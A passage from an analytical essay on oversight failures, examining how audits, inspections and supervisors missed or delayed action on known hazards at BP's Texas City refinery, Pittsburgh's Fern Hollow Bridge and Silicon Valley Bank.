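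Two other accidents that year killed three people. Managers responded mainly by enforcing work rules and disciplining people who broke them. Yet the refinery's leader said nobody had violated the rules in one of these accidents, in which hot water and steam killed two workers. Like the comfort-seeking managers in the English hospital study, BP's managers looked for the cause in frontline behaviour and did not address faults in the plant and its management.

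### What reached the chief executive and the board

BP's policy required each business unit leader to report on safety to the group chief executive every year. But refineries came to send their reports only to the staff of the vice president for refining, who combined them. Managers in Refining and Marketing then compiled a shorter account for the chief executive. The vice president's staff also merged reports from the company's divisions into one for a board committee.

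The division's 2004 report to the chief executive described "real advancements" in safety performance but left out Texas City's three major accidents and three deaths. The CSB found that the safety reports to the board also omitted the accidents.

The need to summarise does not explain the omission of the three deaths well. Shuttle managers had to cut technical detail at each level of review, but three deaths can be reported in one line. The division's leadership also knew about them. In October 2004 the head of Refining and Marketing had attended a presentation by the refinery's leader that included photographs of the people who had died. The CSB did not establish why the deaths were left out, but the division was reporting on its own performance, which gave it a reason to stress its improvement.

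The board was poorly equipped to notice. It had a committee that monitored safety, but no director had specific responsibility for safety or a background in refinery operations or process safety. Even with an accurate summary, the committee might have needed a member who knew why a rising number of leaks was worrying.

After the explosion, BP set up an independent panel on the CSB's recommendation, led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, examined safety culture and corporate oversight at BP's five US refineries. It did not investigate the cause of the explosion. The panel concluded, in a passage the CSB quotes, that BP's structure had produced "a number of weak process safety voices" with no influence over strategy. After merging with Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, BP had broken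 up Amoco's central safety organisation and spread its work among the business units.

According to CBS News, the panel made ten recommendations, including an independent monitor who would report to the board for five years. Such a monitor could give directors information about managers' performance that had not passed through those managers. BP promised to carry out the recommendations (Process Engineering, *BP to act on damning Texas City report*, 2007).

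### Injury rates in place of process safety

The safety figure that counted most at Texas City was the recordable injury rate, the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in a year. The US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), defines this rate. It leaves out deaths, as well as leaks and overflows that hurt nobody, even if they could have killed dozens of people.

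In 2003 and 2004 the injury rate was the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus plan. It determined 10% of the bonus, while cost categories determined 50%. In July 2004, two months after a contractor died in a fall, refinery managers told the head of Refining and Marketing that the injury rate was the "best ever". On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's leader summarised the Telos findings for supervisors and added that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever". BP's vice president for safety in refining said executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not done so because injury rates had improved.

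The Baker Panel credited BP with significant progress in reducing injuries. CBS News reported that the panel criticized BP for treating this trend as evidence about process safety. Between 2002 and 2004, however, the number of incidents per year in which the refinery failed to contain hazardous material rose 52%, from 399 to 607. The CSB describes this as a measure that BP "tracked but not managed".

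Three senior BP process safety engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, had already warned in 2004 that measures such as days away from work are a poor guide to process safety. The warning appeared in their published lessons from a large fire and two other serious incidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000.

He and his colleagues tracked the share of process safety actions that staff completed. It fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, against a target of 90%. The manager dated the decline to 2003, when BP removed the measure from its bonus formula. Budget cuts and frequent changes of leadership may also have contributed, so the figures do not prove that the bonus change caused the decline. But they suggest that managers gave less attention to completing these actions once it no longer affected their pay.

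OSHA, the regulator, also relied on injury figures. According to EHS Today's *CSB* (2007), the investigators faulted OSHA for failing to enforce its process safety standard at plants such as Texas City and for focusing its inspections on sites with high injury rates. A refinery with few injuries and many leaks could therefore avoid attention from both its executives and the government.

### Closing the action and leaving the hazard

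Many of the refinery's actions stayed open, though anyone who looked at the list could see which were overdue. At the end of 2004, the refinery had completed only 33% of the actions from process safety incident investigations.

Maintenance staff told the CSB that they had authority to close a job order even if nobody had finished the work. The refinery's software had no step for checking a repair and no effective way for technicians to report that equipment needed more attention. A manager who saw a job marked complete in the system therefore could not tell whether the equipment worked.

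Tests could be misleading too. The blowdown drum's high-level alarm had no written test procedure, so technicians typically moved its float with a rod. This checked whether the alarm could sound, but not whether rising liquid would lift the float. The tests therefore missed a defect in the float that probably kept the alarm silent on the day of the explosion.

The refinery's safety reviewers had also concluded that overfilling the tower, the hazard that caused the disaster, was not a credible scenario, partly because the tower had a level transmitter and an alarm. Yet nobody classified those instruments as safety-critical, and investigators found no record of maintenance on the transmitter for the previous five years. In those years, the liquid had risen above the transmitter's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups, but operators did not report this and managers did not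 review the computer records.

Sometimes BP completed an action that did not address the finding. The 2003 auditors' first recommendation was that leaders stop tolerating overdue inspections and unaddressed major risks. BP responded with the Compliance Delivery Process, a programme largely about workers' behaviour, and managers could complete all of it without replacing any thin pipes.

In March 2005 the refinery added the completion of process safety actions to its main performance goals. This might have reduced the backlog, but it might also have encouraged staff to mark more unfinished jobs as complete where they could. The completion rate would have been more useful if someone outside the maintenance department had physically checked a sample of the closed jobs.

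BP might still have missed the tower even if it had followed up on the audits better. Neither the 2001 nor the 2004 process safety audit contained a finding about the unit that exploded. The auditors had one week for each audit and concentrated on management systems, with little checking of what people did in the plant. The 2002 study listed instruments among the refinery's reliability problems, but recommended another study to determine what the process units needed.

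The blowdown drum was a clearer missed opportunity. BP's own policy called for replacing it with a flare system, which burns discharged gas instead of releasing it. The CSB found that budget pressure had affected several decisions not to replace the drum. Managers may have deliberately chosen to spend the money elsewhere, which would be a refusal rather than a stall. But they had not properly investigated the danger. Of eight earlier incidents involving this blowdown system, staff had investigated only two as safety incidents and left three out of BP's databases.

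### Whether Texas City is typical

The Texas City case alone cannot show how audits usually perform. In *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) looked for patterns across 44 reports on major accidents. They analysed investigators' *counterfactual* statements, which describe something that could have happened but did not. For instance, an investigator might write that auditors could have found a broken valve if they had inspected the equipment as well as its records.

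The researchers identified nine kinds of audit failure and sorted them into four groups. In one group, auditors misjudged how important a threat was. In another, audits did too little as known problems got worse. In a third, there was confusion about what an audit was for and what it should cover. The last group included neglecting critical hazards, concentrating on paperwork, and "failing silently", the researchers' term for missing a danger while praising the organisation's performance.

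Several of these occurred at Texas City. The missing relief-valve calculations were a known problem for about a decade. The 2003 auditors called personal and behavioural safety strong, and the refinery's leader said that BP's refining executives had "high praise" for the site's auditing process. But the same auditors also described the equipment as poor, so the problem was less their silence than BP's decision to respond weakly to a clear warning.

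Allford, in *The process safety audit*, compares Texas City with a fire later in 2005 at Buncefield, a fuel depot in England. Britain's safety regulator found that auditors at Buncefield had checked whether a safety system existed, but not whether people used it or whether it worked. The Baker Panel similarly criticized BP's audits for focusing on legal compliance. Bjelle and Sydnes, in *Auditing Industrial Safety Management*, found a related mismatch in a Norwegian case study. The companies managed safety largely through operating experience, with few formal procedures, while outside auditors concentrated on formal documents.

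The choice of auditor may contribute to this. Allford describes a survey of large multinational companies in which over half relied entirely on auditors from other sites in the same business, as BP did for its process safety audits. Such auditors know where to look, but they may share the audited site's blind spots. The internal audit teams proposed for AI companies could have the same problem. Allford reports that companies were trying unannounced audits and comparing their methods with those of other firms. Some process safety specialists still consider audits useful, especially alongside other ways of checking a plant.

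The 44 accident reports that Hutchinson and colleagues studied are a sample of failures. If an audit led someone to replace a corroded pipe and this prevented an accident, no investigation would have recorded the audit's success. The reports therefore provide a useful list of ways audits can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often audits fail.

Tracking corrective actions at sites that have had no accident would avoid some of this bias. *Audit masquerade*, by Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, examines what corrective actions change and argues in its subtitle that audits provide "comfort rather than treatment for serious safety problems". BP's response to the 2003 audit fits that description well, since a behaviour programme could reassure executives while the equipment stayed in poor condition. On the podcast *The Safety of Work*, Hutchinson called audits "very socio-political" because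 of the power and conflicting interests involved. If he is right, better checklists will not be enough, because managers will still have reasons to prefer actions that are cheap to complete.

Still, some findings about paperwork involve serious hazards. The tower's level transmitter probably gave a false reading because its outdated data sheet listed the wrong specific gravity (relative density) for the liquid. An auditor who reported the sheet would have identified an apparently clerical fault that helped cause 15 deaths. Correcting the sheet would have been enough to close the finding. To remove the hazard, a technician would also have had to recalibrate the transmitter and check its reading against the liquid level in the sight glass, which first had to be cleaned.

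## Fern Hollow Bridge: repeated recommendations that the owner did not carry out

At Texas City, BP owned the refinery, employed many of the auditors and controlled the money for repairs. Three levels of government were responsible for Pittsburgh's Fern Hollow Bridge, and private engineering firms inspected it. From 2007 the inspectors repeatedly recommended repairs to the bridge's corroded steel legs. The city had still not made them when the bridge fell on 28 January 2022. Nobody died, but two of the nine people in the vehicles were seriously injured and two had minor injuries.

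### Who inspected, who owned and who oversaw

The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) sets national standards for bridge inspection and checks that states follow them. Pennsylvania's transport department, PennDOT, had to make sure that inspections of all public road bridges in the state, except those owned by federal agencies or tribal governments, met those standards. The city of Pittsburgh owned the Fern Hollow Bridge and was responsible for having it inspected and maintained. The city could have hired its own inspectors but chose to use engineers under contract to PennDOT.

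Three firms inspected the bridge between 2005 and 2021. They sent their reports to the city and PennDOT, with separate letters about priority items. PennDOT reviewed the inspections and filed them with the FHWA, according to *State, local and federal officials have changed bridge care since Fern Hollow* (Pittsburgh Union Progress, 2024).

The NTSB set out what the city, PennDOT and the FHWA could each do. The city could order repairs. PennDOT could not compel a local owner to carry them out, but it could require more frequent inspections, lower the weight limit or close the bridge. The FHWA had no direct authority over the city, but it could require PennDOT to correct a faulty inspection programme. If PennDOT failed to do so, the FHWA could direct some of the state's federal funding to the problem.

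Upkeep depended largely on the city's budget. Larger projects could draw on other money. After the collapse, for example, the city worked with PennDOT and a regional commission to bring forward $50 million for another deteriorating bridge. It is unclear whether the city could have obtained such help for Fern Hollow's legs. PennDOT's strongest power was to close the bridge, but that would have cut a road that carried about 21,000 vehicles a day.

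### From blocked drains to a broken leg

The bridge opened in 1973 and stood on four sloping legs. Its designers used weathering steel, which normally needs no paint because it forms a dense layer of rust that protects the metal underneath. The layer forms only if the steel regularly dries out. At Fern Hollow the deck drains clogged, so water ran down the legs and collected with dirt and leaves at the bottom. The steel there stayed wet and kept corroding.

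Each leg had two thick outer plates, called flanges, with a thinner plate, the web, between them. Near the foot, where the leg narrowed sharply, the load tended to pull the flanges apart. A crosswise steel plate, called the transverse tie plate, held them together. It was originally three-quarters of an inch thick, but on the southwest leg much of it had lost about seven-eighths of its thickness.

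The NTSB concluded that this tie plate failed first. A flange then separated from the web, the leg folded, and the west end of the bridge dropped from its support within about two seconds. Computer modelling agreed with the physical evidence. In the model, the bridge with uncorroded legs could carry that morning's traffic, even with twice the planned thickness of asphalt on the deck.

### What the inspectors recommended

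Inspectors gave each recommendation a priority from 0 to 5. Priority 0 called for a response within seven days, priority 1 for work within six months, and priority 2 for work by the next routine inspection, which for this bridge meant within 24 months. Priority 5 was for routine work in the next maintenance cycle. The table includes the main recommendations and one item from the city's own repair plan.

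| Date | What inspectors or planners called for | Priority | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2021 | Unblock the deck drains | Mostly routine | The city had them cleared by 2009; some had clogged again by 2011 |
| 2005–2021 | Clean debris off the steel | 5, from 2009 | The city did not do it |
| 2007–2021 | Reinforce the legs' rusted stiffeners (ribs that resist buckling) and repair holes | 2 | The city did neither |
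| 2007–2021 | Paint corroded areas of the legs | 2 | The city planned a protective coating for 2009, postponed it and never applied it |
| 2007 | Replace cross-braces between the legs | City repair plan | Contractors fitted steel cables in 2009 as a temporary measure; the city never replaced the braces |
| 2013 | Analyse the bridge's stability without working cross-braces | "Immediate attention" | An engineering firm did so in 2014, and the weight limit fell from 40 tons to 26 |
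| 2017–2018 | Repair and straighten weight-limit signs | 1 | The city had finished by September 2019 |
| 2017–2018 | Repair or remove a failing cross-brace | 1, then 0 | The city removed it |

In 2005 inspectors recorded a 2-by-4-inch hole in the southwest leg. By 2013 they were reporting a hole 11 inches square, and by 2015 holes a foot square.

The city eventually acted on all four recommendations that inspectors graded 0, the top priority, but not always quickly. Two concerned weight-limit signs, one a corroded light pole, and one a failing brace. Inspectors raised the brace to priority 0 in September 2018, which gave the city seven days to act. In December, a resident posted a photograph of a brace that had rusted through. He later said that workers removed it within a couple of weeks.

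Lower-priority recommendations received much less attention. PennDOT recorded them in its tracking system, but its regular reports covered only priorities 0 and 1. Its assistant chief bridge engineer told investigators that a priority 2 item would "fall off of any type of report" the department had. In 2018, PennDOT required extra inspections because the city was late with high-priority work on the signs, but it put no comparable pressure on the city over the legs.

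By September 2021, the recommendation to reinforce the legs had passed its 24-month deadline seven times. Inspectors kept repeating it at priority 2, although they had raised the brace recommendation from priority 1 to 0 after a year. If PennDOT had raised the priority of structural repairs each time an owner missed a deadline, the leg recommendation would have entered its regular reports in 2009. Such a rule would have to exclude minor items, or the reports would soon become too long to be useful.

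### The mistaken weight limit

A *load rating* is a calculation of how much traffic a bridge can safely carry in its present condition. The 2014 rating produced the 26-ton limit that was still in force when the bridge fell. The bus on the bridge weighed about 22 tons, within the limit. The NTSB and the FHWA found three errors in the calculation, all of which made the bridge seem stronger than it was.

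First, the engineers assumed that the asphalt was 3 inches thick, as the 2013 inspection report stated. After the collapse, investigators found that it was nearly twice as thick. The extra asphalt made the bridge about 17% heavier than in the 2014 calculation, leaving less capacity for vehicles.

The second error concerned buckling, the sideways bowing that occurs when someone presses on the ends of a thin ruler. Engineers multiply a column's length *L* by a factor *K*, which depends on how firmly its ends and sides are held. For a slender column, the load that causes buckling is proportional to 1/(*KL*)², so doubling *K* cuts that load to a quarter. The 2014 calculation used a value of *K* that assumed firm support for the legs. By then the cross-braces no longer worked, and the cables that had taken over from them could not provide that support.

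Third, the engineers accounted for the missing steel by spreading the loss along each leg. If a one-foot section of a 60-foot leg has lost half its steel, the loss averaged over the whole leg is less than 1%, but the leg can still fail at that section. The method was an accepted way to study how a leg behaves as a whole, but it could not show what would happen around a large hole.

Correcting any one of these errors would have lowered the rating. With all three corrected, the NTSB calculated a weight limit of less than 3 tons, low enough to require closure. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the bridge "would have, should have, been closed" if engineers had done the calculations correctly in 2014 (PublicSource, 2024).

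The city's paving records were too poor to show when the asphalt became so thick, though some of the extra asphalt could date from a resurfacing in 2017. But the investigators considered the loss of steel much more important than the asphalt, and inspectors had already documented large holes by 2013.

The wrong weight limit also affected which problems looked urgent. The city repaired and straightened signs showing a limit more than eight times the correct one, while the holes that should have led to a lower limit remained at priority 2.

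### Correct findings and poor inspections

For years, inspectors correctly reported the blocked drains, the debris and the holes, which was enough for the city to know that it should clear the drains and repair the legs. The engineer who signed the inspection reports from 2015 to 2019 told investigators that blocked drains were the main problem on almost all the city's bridges. He said he had told the city to "clean the thing, clean the thing", and nothing happened.

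But the inspections were poor. Inspectors often measured steel without first removing the rust, which makes the remaining metal seem thicker than it is. They also failed to record how much sound steel remained around the holes. From 2019 they rated the legs in the worst category for individual parts, which called for a structural review, but they did not recommend one and nobody carried one out.

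Inspectors also rated the bridge's main structure too highly. From 2011 onwards, they gave it a 4, or "poor", on a national scale from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). The FHWA later judged that it deserved a 3 or even a 2. The engineer explained that inspectors "were always told not to base the overall rating on one condition". This makes sense for minor damage, but much less for damage to a leg whose failure would bring down the bridge.

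At the time, PennDOT required its extra independent review only for bridges that scored 3 or lower, so Fern Hollow, with its generous score of 4, did not get one. The score also made the bridge stand out less nationally, because about 7% of American bridges, or roughly 43,000, score 4 or lower on at least one main component.

The most damaging mistake was that engineers did not classify the legs as fracture-critical. A *fracture-critical member* is a steel part that is at least partly in tension (being pulled) and whose failure would probably cause a partial or total collapse. Inspectors must examine such parts from within arm's length. The engineer who had complained about the drains left the legs out of the bridge's 2016 plan for these inspections because he thought they were only in compression. An earlier plan had also left them out. In fact, the upper two-thirds of each leg would be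 in tension under the loads the bridge was designed for, and the tie plate near the foot was also in tension.

Since 2009, PennDOT's manual had listed corrosion holes in certain fracture-critical parts as an example of a priority 0 problem. The NTSB therefore concluded that classifying the legs correctly would probably have led to a priority 0 rating and action within seven days. The slow removal of the brace makes seven days seem optimistic, but that rating would at least have put the legs in PennDOT's regular reports.

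The board thought accurate measurements of the remaining steel would probably not have changed the city's response, since the city was already ignoring repair recommendations. This may underestimate the value of the measurements, because they could have led to a new load rating, and a rating below 3 tons would have required closure whether or not the city had money for repairs.

The board named the city's failure to act as the probable cause. It treated the poor inspections, the incomplete list of fracture-critical parts, the wrong load rating and PennDOT's weak oversight as contributing factors. That ranking is fair because even a priority 2 recommendation had a deadline, which the city missed repeatedly, although the inspectors' mistakes made the findings easier to ignore.

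### What the federal overseer could see

The FHWA judged Pennsylvania's inspection programme on 23 measures, such as inspectors' qualifications and the timing of inspections. Only the measure on critical findings dealt directly with follow-up to serious defects, so PennDOT could score well while a city left ordinary repairs undone. From 2018 to 2021, PennDOT met the standard on all 23 measures, either fully or with minor deficiencies.

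The review for the year ending in March 2022 was more critical. In a sample of 19 bridges, the FHWA found seven load ratings that were inaccurate, relied on invalid assumptions or had serious gaps in their documentation. The sample concentrated on two other districts of the state, so Fern Hollow's faulty rating was not an isolated error.

A case from Mississippi suggests that federal reviewers could achieve more when inspection scores were accurate. In 2017 the FHWA found 120 bridges there that were still open even though a main part of their structure had a score of 2. It planned to visit a sample, but four of the first six needed closure or repairs to stay open, so it expanded the review. The governor eventually declared a state of emergency, and 378 bridges closed. A similar search would have missed Fern Hollow because its scores were higher than 2.

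### Money, staff and missing records

Pittsburgh had few resources for this work. The city owns 146 bridges, according to Pittsburgh Union Progress (2024), and from 2018 to 2021 it spent $1.199 million on inspecting, maintaining and repairing them, or roughly $2,000 per bridge a year. It had no regular schedule for cleaning Fern Hollow's drains and no staff of its own to do it. A consultant later estimated that the city's bridges would need nearly $500 million of improvements over 32 years.

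The administration of Ed Gainey, who became mayor 25 days before the collapse, told PublicSource that the city had lacked "sufficient personnel or budgeted funds" for bridge maintenance. It also blamed slow purchasing and contracting. Kent Harries, an engineering professor at the University of Pittsburgh, warned that a lack of resources would probably continue to limit local governments after the collapse.

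A shortage of money does not fully explain why the city left repairs undone. From 2019 the city had a contract for bridge maintenance and repair, which it used on other bridges where inspectors had reported urgent structural problems, but it had no record of using it at Fern Hollow. The city seems to have allocated its limited money according to the inspectors' grades, so the wrong grade may have lowered the bridge's priority. The city also repaved the bridge in 2017 without repairing the legs underneath. In 2009 it had postponed the protective coating because of the weather, and an engineer involved in the project told investigators that traffic disruption was another reason.

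The city may have left some of the recommended work undone because it chose to spend the money elsewhere. The NTSB's lead investigator, Dennis Collins, said his team could not find out why the city did not do the work, because it kept poor records and many staff had left (Pittsburgh Union Progress). If officials did decide to put other bridges first, they left no explanation that PennDOT or the public could challenge.

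### Changes after the collapse

PennDOT revised its procedures in November 2022. It told inspectors to clean steel before measuring it, verify asphalt thickness, and check whether any priority 2 items should be priority 0 or 1. It also extended its independent review to bridges with a score of 4. A spokeswoman told Pittsburgh Union Progress that inspection reports now had a cover sheet highlighting major findings, and that PennDOT would automatically review load limits every ten years.

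A cover sheet should help a busy official who might not read a long report, but it does not require the owner to act. Its value also depends on who decides which problems count as major. If inspectors had chosen them by the old priority grades, they might have listed the crooked signs and left out the holes.

The city made changes too. It hired more bridge staff, started cleaning drains and joints on 29 bridges, and spent $1.267 million on bridge inspection, maintenance and repair in the year to July 2023, more than its total for the four calendar years before the collapse. It also asked PennDOT for a say in choosing inspection firms, TribLive reported. This might help the city avoid careless inspectors, but it would also give the city some influence over who audits it.

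In February 2024 the NTSB issued 11 new recommendations:

- It asked the FHWA to require a one-time review of fracture-critical inspection plans for bridges with similar legs, improve its guidance on finding parts in tension, add guidance on measuring asphalt without damaging the deck, review load ratings on deteriorating bridges, and use Fern Hollow in training.
- It asked the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials, which publishes a manual for evaluating bridges, to add guidance on parts in tension and on measuring asphalt.
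- It asked PennDOT to publish an evaluation of the city's reforms, and yearly statewide totals showing whether owners complete recommended repairs.
- It asked the city to keep proper paving records and help PennDOT with the evaluation.

Most of these would improve inspections and calculations. Only three deal mainly with whether owners carry out repairs, and none would give PennDOT the power to order repairs. Yearly totals could show a growing backlog, but they would not identify a bridge with holes in its legs unless PennDOT published the details.

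In the same month, the NTSB also closed the earlier recommendation on weathering-steel bridges, which dealt more directly with repairs. The FHWA had given owners until December 2024, ten months later, to finish certain repairs.

The NTSB (2024) sent out the 11 new recommendations on 21 March and asked for replies within 90 days. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette noted that the board cannot enforce its recommendations. PennDOT had said in February, when the board had only just adopted them, that it had already carried out many of them. That was the department's own assessment, and it does not establish their status in 2025 or 2026. The board publishes the replies, so outsiders can compare what each recipient promised with what it has done.

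## Silicon Valley Bank: inspectors who had legal powers and delayed using them

Unlike Pennsylvania's transport department, which could not order Pittsburgh to repair a bridge, bank supervisors in the United States can fine a bank, restrict its business and remove its managers. Yet when Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on 10 March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing an enforcement document and had not delivered it.

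SVB took deposits mainly from technology start-ups and their investors. About 94% of its deposits exceeded the government insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank put much of that money into long-term bonds at low fixed interest rates. When rates rose in 2022, those bonds lost value because investors could buy new ones that paid more. On 8 March 2023, SVB's parent company announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day. On 10 March they asked for another $100 billion, and California's banking regulator closed the bank.

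Two reviews examined how supervisors handled SVB. The Federal Reserve published the first on 28 April 2023, and its *Executive Summary* gives the main conclusions. According to the Federal Reserve's *2023 April SVB Preface* (2023), staff prepared the review in under seven weeks, and longer work might lead to different conclusions. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG) published the second, *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), that September.

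### How examiners grade findings and enforce them

Federal Reserve examiners give findings one of two grades. A *matter requiring attention* (MRA) is a problem that the bank must address within a reasonable time. A *matter requiring immediate attention* (MRIA) is important and urgent enough that the bank must address it at once. In practice, an MRIA could stay open for years. One of SVB's open MRIAs, on fixing weaknesses in its computer systems, dated from June 2020.

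Supervisors also rate each bank as a whole and on subjects such as management and liquidity, its ability to pay out cash when customers ask for it. If a large bank's parent company gets the second-lowest of four ratings in any of three areas, supervisors are expected to take informal enforcement action unless they have a good reason not to. They usually draw up a *memorandum of understanding*, a confidential agreement in which the bank commits to fixing specific problems. If that is not enough, they can take formal action, such as a binding order or a fine.

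The Federal Reserve published a list of SVB's 31 open findings, which the table groups by subject.

| Subject | Open findings | Of which MRIAs |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, data security and outside suppliers | 15 | 7 |
| Liquidity | 6 | 2 |
| Board, internal audit and risk management | 3 | 3 |
| Lending and credit losses | 3 | 0 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 | 0 |
| Trust services | 1 | 0 |
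| Interest-rate risk | 1 | 0 |

SVB's 31 findings were about three times the number at similar banks. This does not prove that SVB was three times as badly run, because supervisors had begun to examine it much more closely. They spent 24,719 hours on the bank in 2022, up from 7,919 in 2019, and issued 16 of the 31 findings in its last ten months.

### Sixteen months with a liquidity finding

From 16 to 27 August 2021, examiners reviewed how SVB managed its liquidity. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023), the regional branch that supervised SVB, sent the resulting letter to the bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, on 2 November 2021. It contained all six of the liquidity findings still open when SVB failed.

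One of them concerned the bank's stress test, a calculation of whether it could keep paying depositors through a crisis. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, examiners objected that the crisis in the bank's scenario developed too slowly and that its assumptions about depositors relied on comparisons with banks unlike SVB. Examiners also found that SVB had not properly tested the sources it planned to borrow from in an emergency.

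SVB responded by building a better stress test, which soon showed that the bank would run short of cash in a crisis. The new test measured the hazard more accurately but did not reduce it. On 1 July 2022 SVB became subject to a rule that required it to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of stress, and it apparently broke the rule from the start.

Managers and supervisors both called the 30-day gap an "operational" shortfall, meaning that SVB owned plenty of bonds but had not arranged to raise cash against them quickly enough. The Federal Reserve's reviewers later concluded that supervisors should have issued an MRIA telling the bank to raise more cash immediately. Instead, on 17 August 2022, supervisors rated the bank's liquidity satisfactory and wrote that its buffer was sufficient. Two weeks later the 30-day shortfall was about $18 billion.

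In October, SVB's managers changed some of the test's assumptions, which cut the cash the test required by about $13 billion without adding any cash to the bank. The supervisors knew about the change but planned to assess it in an annual review that would begin in January. On 1 December, they warned senior officials in a memo that liquidity would be SVB's greatest weakness in a recession. Clients had already withdrawn a net $49 billion that year.

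The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* describes a ratings meeting in January 2023 at which staff noted that SVB's liquidity rating might go up or down depending on what depositors did next. The preliminary conclusion of the annual review was that the stress test was still inadequate. On 14 February, 23 days before the run, staff briefed the Federal Reserve's governors on the effects of rising interest rates and named SVB as an example of a bank at risk.

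During the run, SVB could not move its bonds quickly enough to borrow against them from the Federal Reserve. It had not made a test transaction in 2022, although in November 2021 examiners had criticised its testing. The reviewers thought better preparation would probably not have saved the bank from so large a run, but might have made its failure more orderly. To prevent the failure, supervisors would have had to act on the wider danger that the bank had nervous depositors and money tied up in bonds that were losing value.

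Examiners were even slower to record a finding about the risk from SVB's bonds. The bank had breached its own limit on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. Examiners noticed weaknesses in how it managed this risk but mentioned them only in conversation or written advisories, which did not count as findings. In April 2022 the bank's managers dealt with a breach by assuming that depositors would leave their money in the bank for longer. Examiners issued their first formal finding, a Matter Requiring Attention (MRA), on 15 November 2022 and scheduled a full review for May 2023. By the end of 2022, the bonds that SVB intended to hold until they matured had lost about $15.2 billion in value, nearly as much as the bank's entire capital of $15.5 billion. Accounting rules let SVB leave these losses out of its capital figure.

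### A bank that outgrew its supervisors

SVB's assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. This moved the bank from a supervision programme for regional banks to a stricter one for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. The threshold had been $50 billion until 2018. The Federal Reserve raised it after Congress relaxed the law, and the higher threshold delayed stricter supervision of SVB by at least three years.

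The regional programme suited a more ordinary bank than SVB. A computer model that helped plan the programme's examinations recommended spending 3,920 hours on SVB's lending in 2019 and 50 hours on its liquidity. In 2020, officials decided that the pandemic posed little risk to SVB because its customers were technology companies rather than restaurants or hotels. They cancelled five examinations that year.

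Replacing SVB's supervisory team took longer than the growth that made the change necessary. The San Francisco branch asked for 12 more staff in March 2021 and received approval for the last of them in June, but the new team was not complete until August 2022. Meanwhile, the old team finished the annual examination it had started on 30 November 2020. It reported on 3 May 2021, rating SVB's management satisfactory and its liquidity strong. The bank's assets grew from $113 billion at the end of 2020 to about $161 billion by June 2021, so by the time its managers read the report, the quoted findings rested on evidence from when the bank was much smaller.

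Fast growth can also hide the need for action. Deposits and profits rise at once, while the losses from poor controls may take years to appear. The regional team treated SVB's strong financial results as a reason to keep its management rating satisfactory, even as they recorded weak controls. Yearly examinations are badly suited to a bank growing this fast. Supervisors could instead start a new examination whenever a bank has grown by a set percentage, and include specialists from the next supervisory programme before the bank moves into it. The Federal Reserve OIG recommended earlier involvement of this kind by specialists, and the central bank agreed to develop guidance.

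SVB's growth explains much of the delay in 2021 but little of it in late 2022, when the bank had stopped growing and the large-bank team was fully staffed.

### Waiting for agreement and more evidence

In October and November 2021 the new team considered lowering SVB's governance rating. Its colleagues had judged the bank satisfactory a few months earlier, and supervisors decided they needed more evidence to overturn that judgement. Officials in Washington allowed them to postpone the ratings by six months. An examination in early 2022 found serious weaknesses in the board, internal audit and risk management, and supervisors issued the lower rating on 17 August 2022.

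In that letter, which the Federal Reserve (2023) released after the collapse, supervisors said they would begin work on a memorandum of understanding "shortly". The San Francisco branch, two divisions in Washington and California's regulator all helped draft it. They also waited to see whether upcoming examinations would give them anything to add. The draft the reviewers cite is dated 10 March 2023, the day the bank closed.

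Supervisors took one firmer step in the meantime. In September 2022 the Federal Reserve declared that SVB was not well managed and barred its parent company from certain acquisitions. The restriction did not change the bank's deposits or bonds.

The San Francisco branch had the formal authority to change ratings without Washington's approval, but in practice it sought agreement from staff there. Those staff also graded the branch's work each year, which gave its supervisors a reason to avoid disagreeing with them. For 2022, the Washington staff rated San Francisco's supervision of large banks "Strong".

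Some caution was reasonable, because a lower rating restricts a bank's business and supervisors should be able to defend it. But another examination was always coming, so supervisors could keep waiting indefinitely. They could have required temporary safeguards, such as limits on risk or an independent review, while they gathered the rest of their evidence.

Publicity was also a danger, because news that supervisors distrust a bank can start a run. That is a good reason to keep a memorandum confidential, but it doesn't justify taking seven months to write one. As SVB's ratings fell, officials considered removing Becker from the San Francisco branch's board of directors. They kept him partly to avoid alerting the market, and the inspector general heard no evidence that he had influenced supervision.

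### Whether policy signals discouraged firmness

Federal Reserve staff told the April reviewers that after 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. Nobody had written this down as a policy, but the reviewers concluded that the pressure had slowed supervisors and sometimes stopped them from acting. In February 2021, for instance, staff told SVB to expect a memorandum about its technology problems, but later dropped the memorandum because they felt policymakers would not pursue it.

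The inspector general described the same episode without blaming that pressure, saying that officials consulted California's regulator and chose to monitor the bank's progress instead. The law firm Davis Polk (2023) emphasised this difference between the two reviews. It argued that weakening banks' procedural protections would be a mistake if supervisors had failed mainly because they did not focus on SVB's particular risks.

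The April review's explanation warrants some caution. Michael Barr, the vice chair for supervision, had requested the review, and it criticised the approach of his predecessor, Randal Quarles. The anonymous blogger bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, also quotes inspector general reviews from 2009 to 2011 which found that examiners had identified risks but acted too late. The staff interviews are still good evidence that the signals made matters worse, but supervisors had been slow to escalate long before Quarles took office.

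### Whether too many findings hid the important ones

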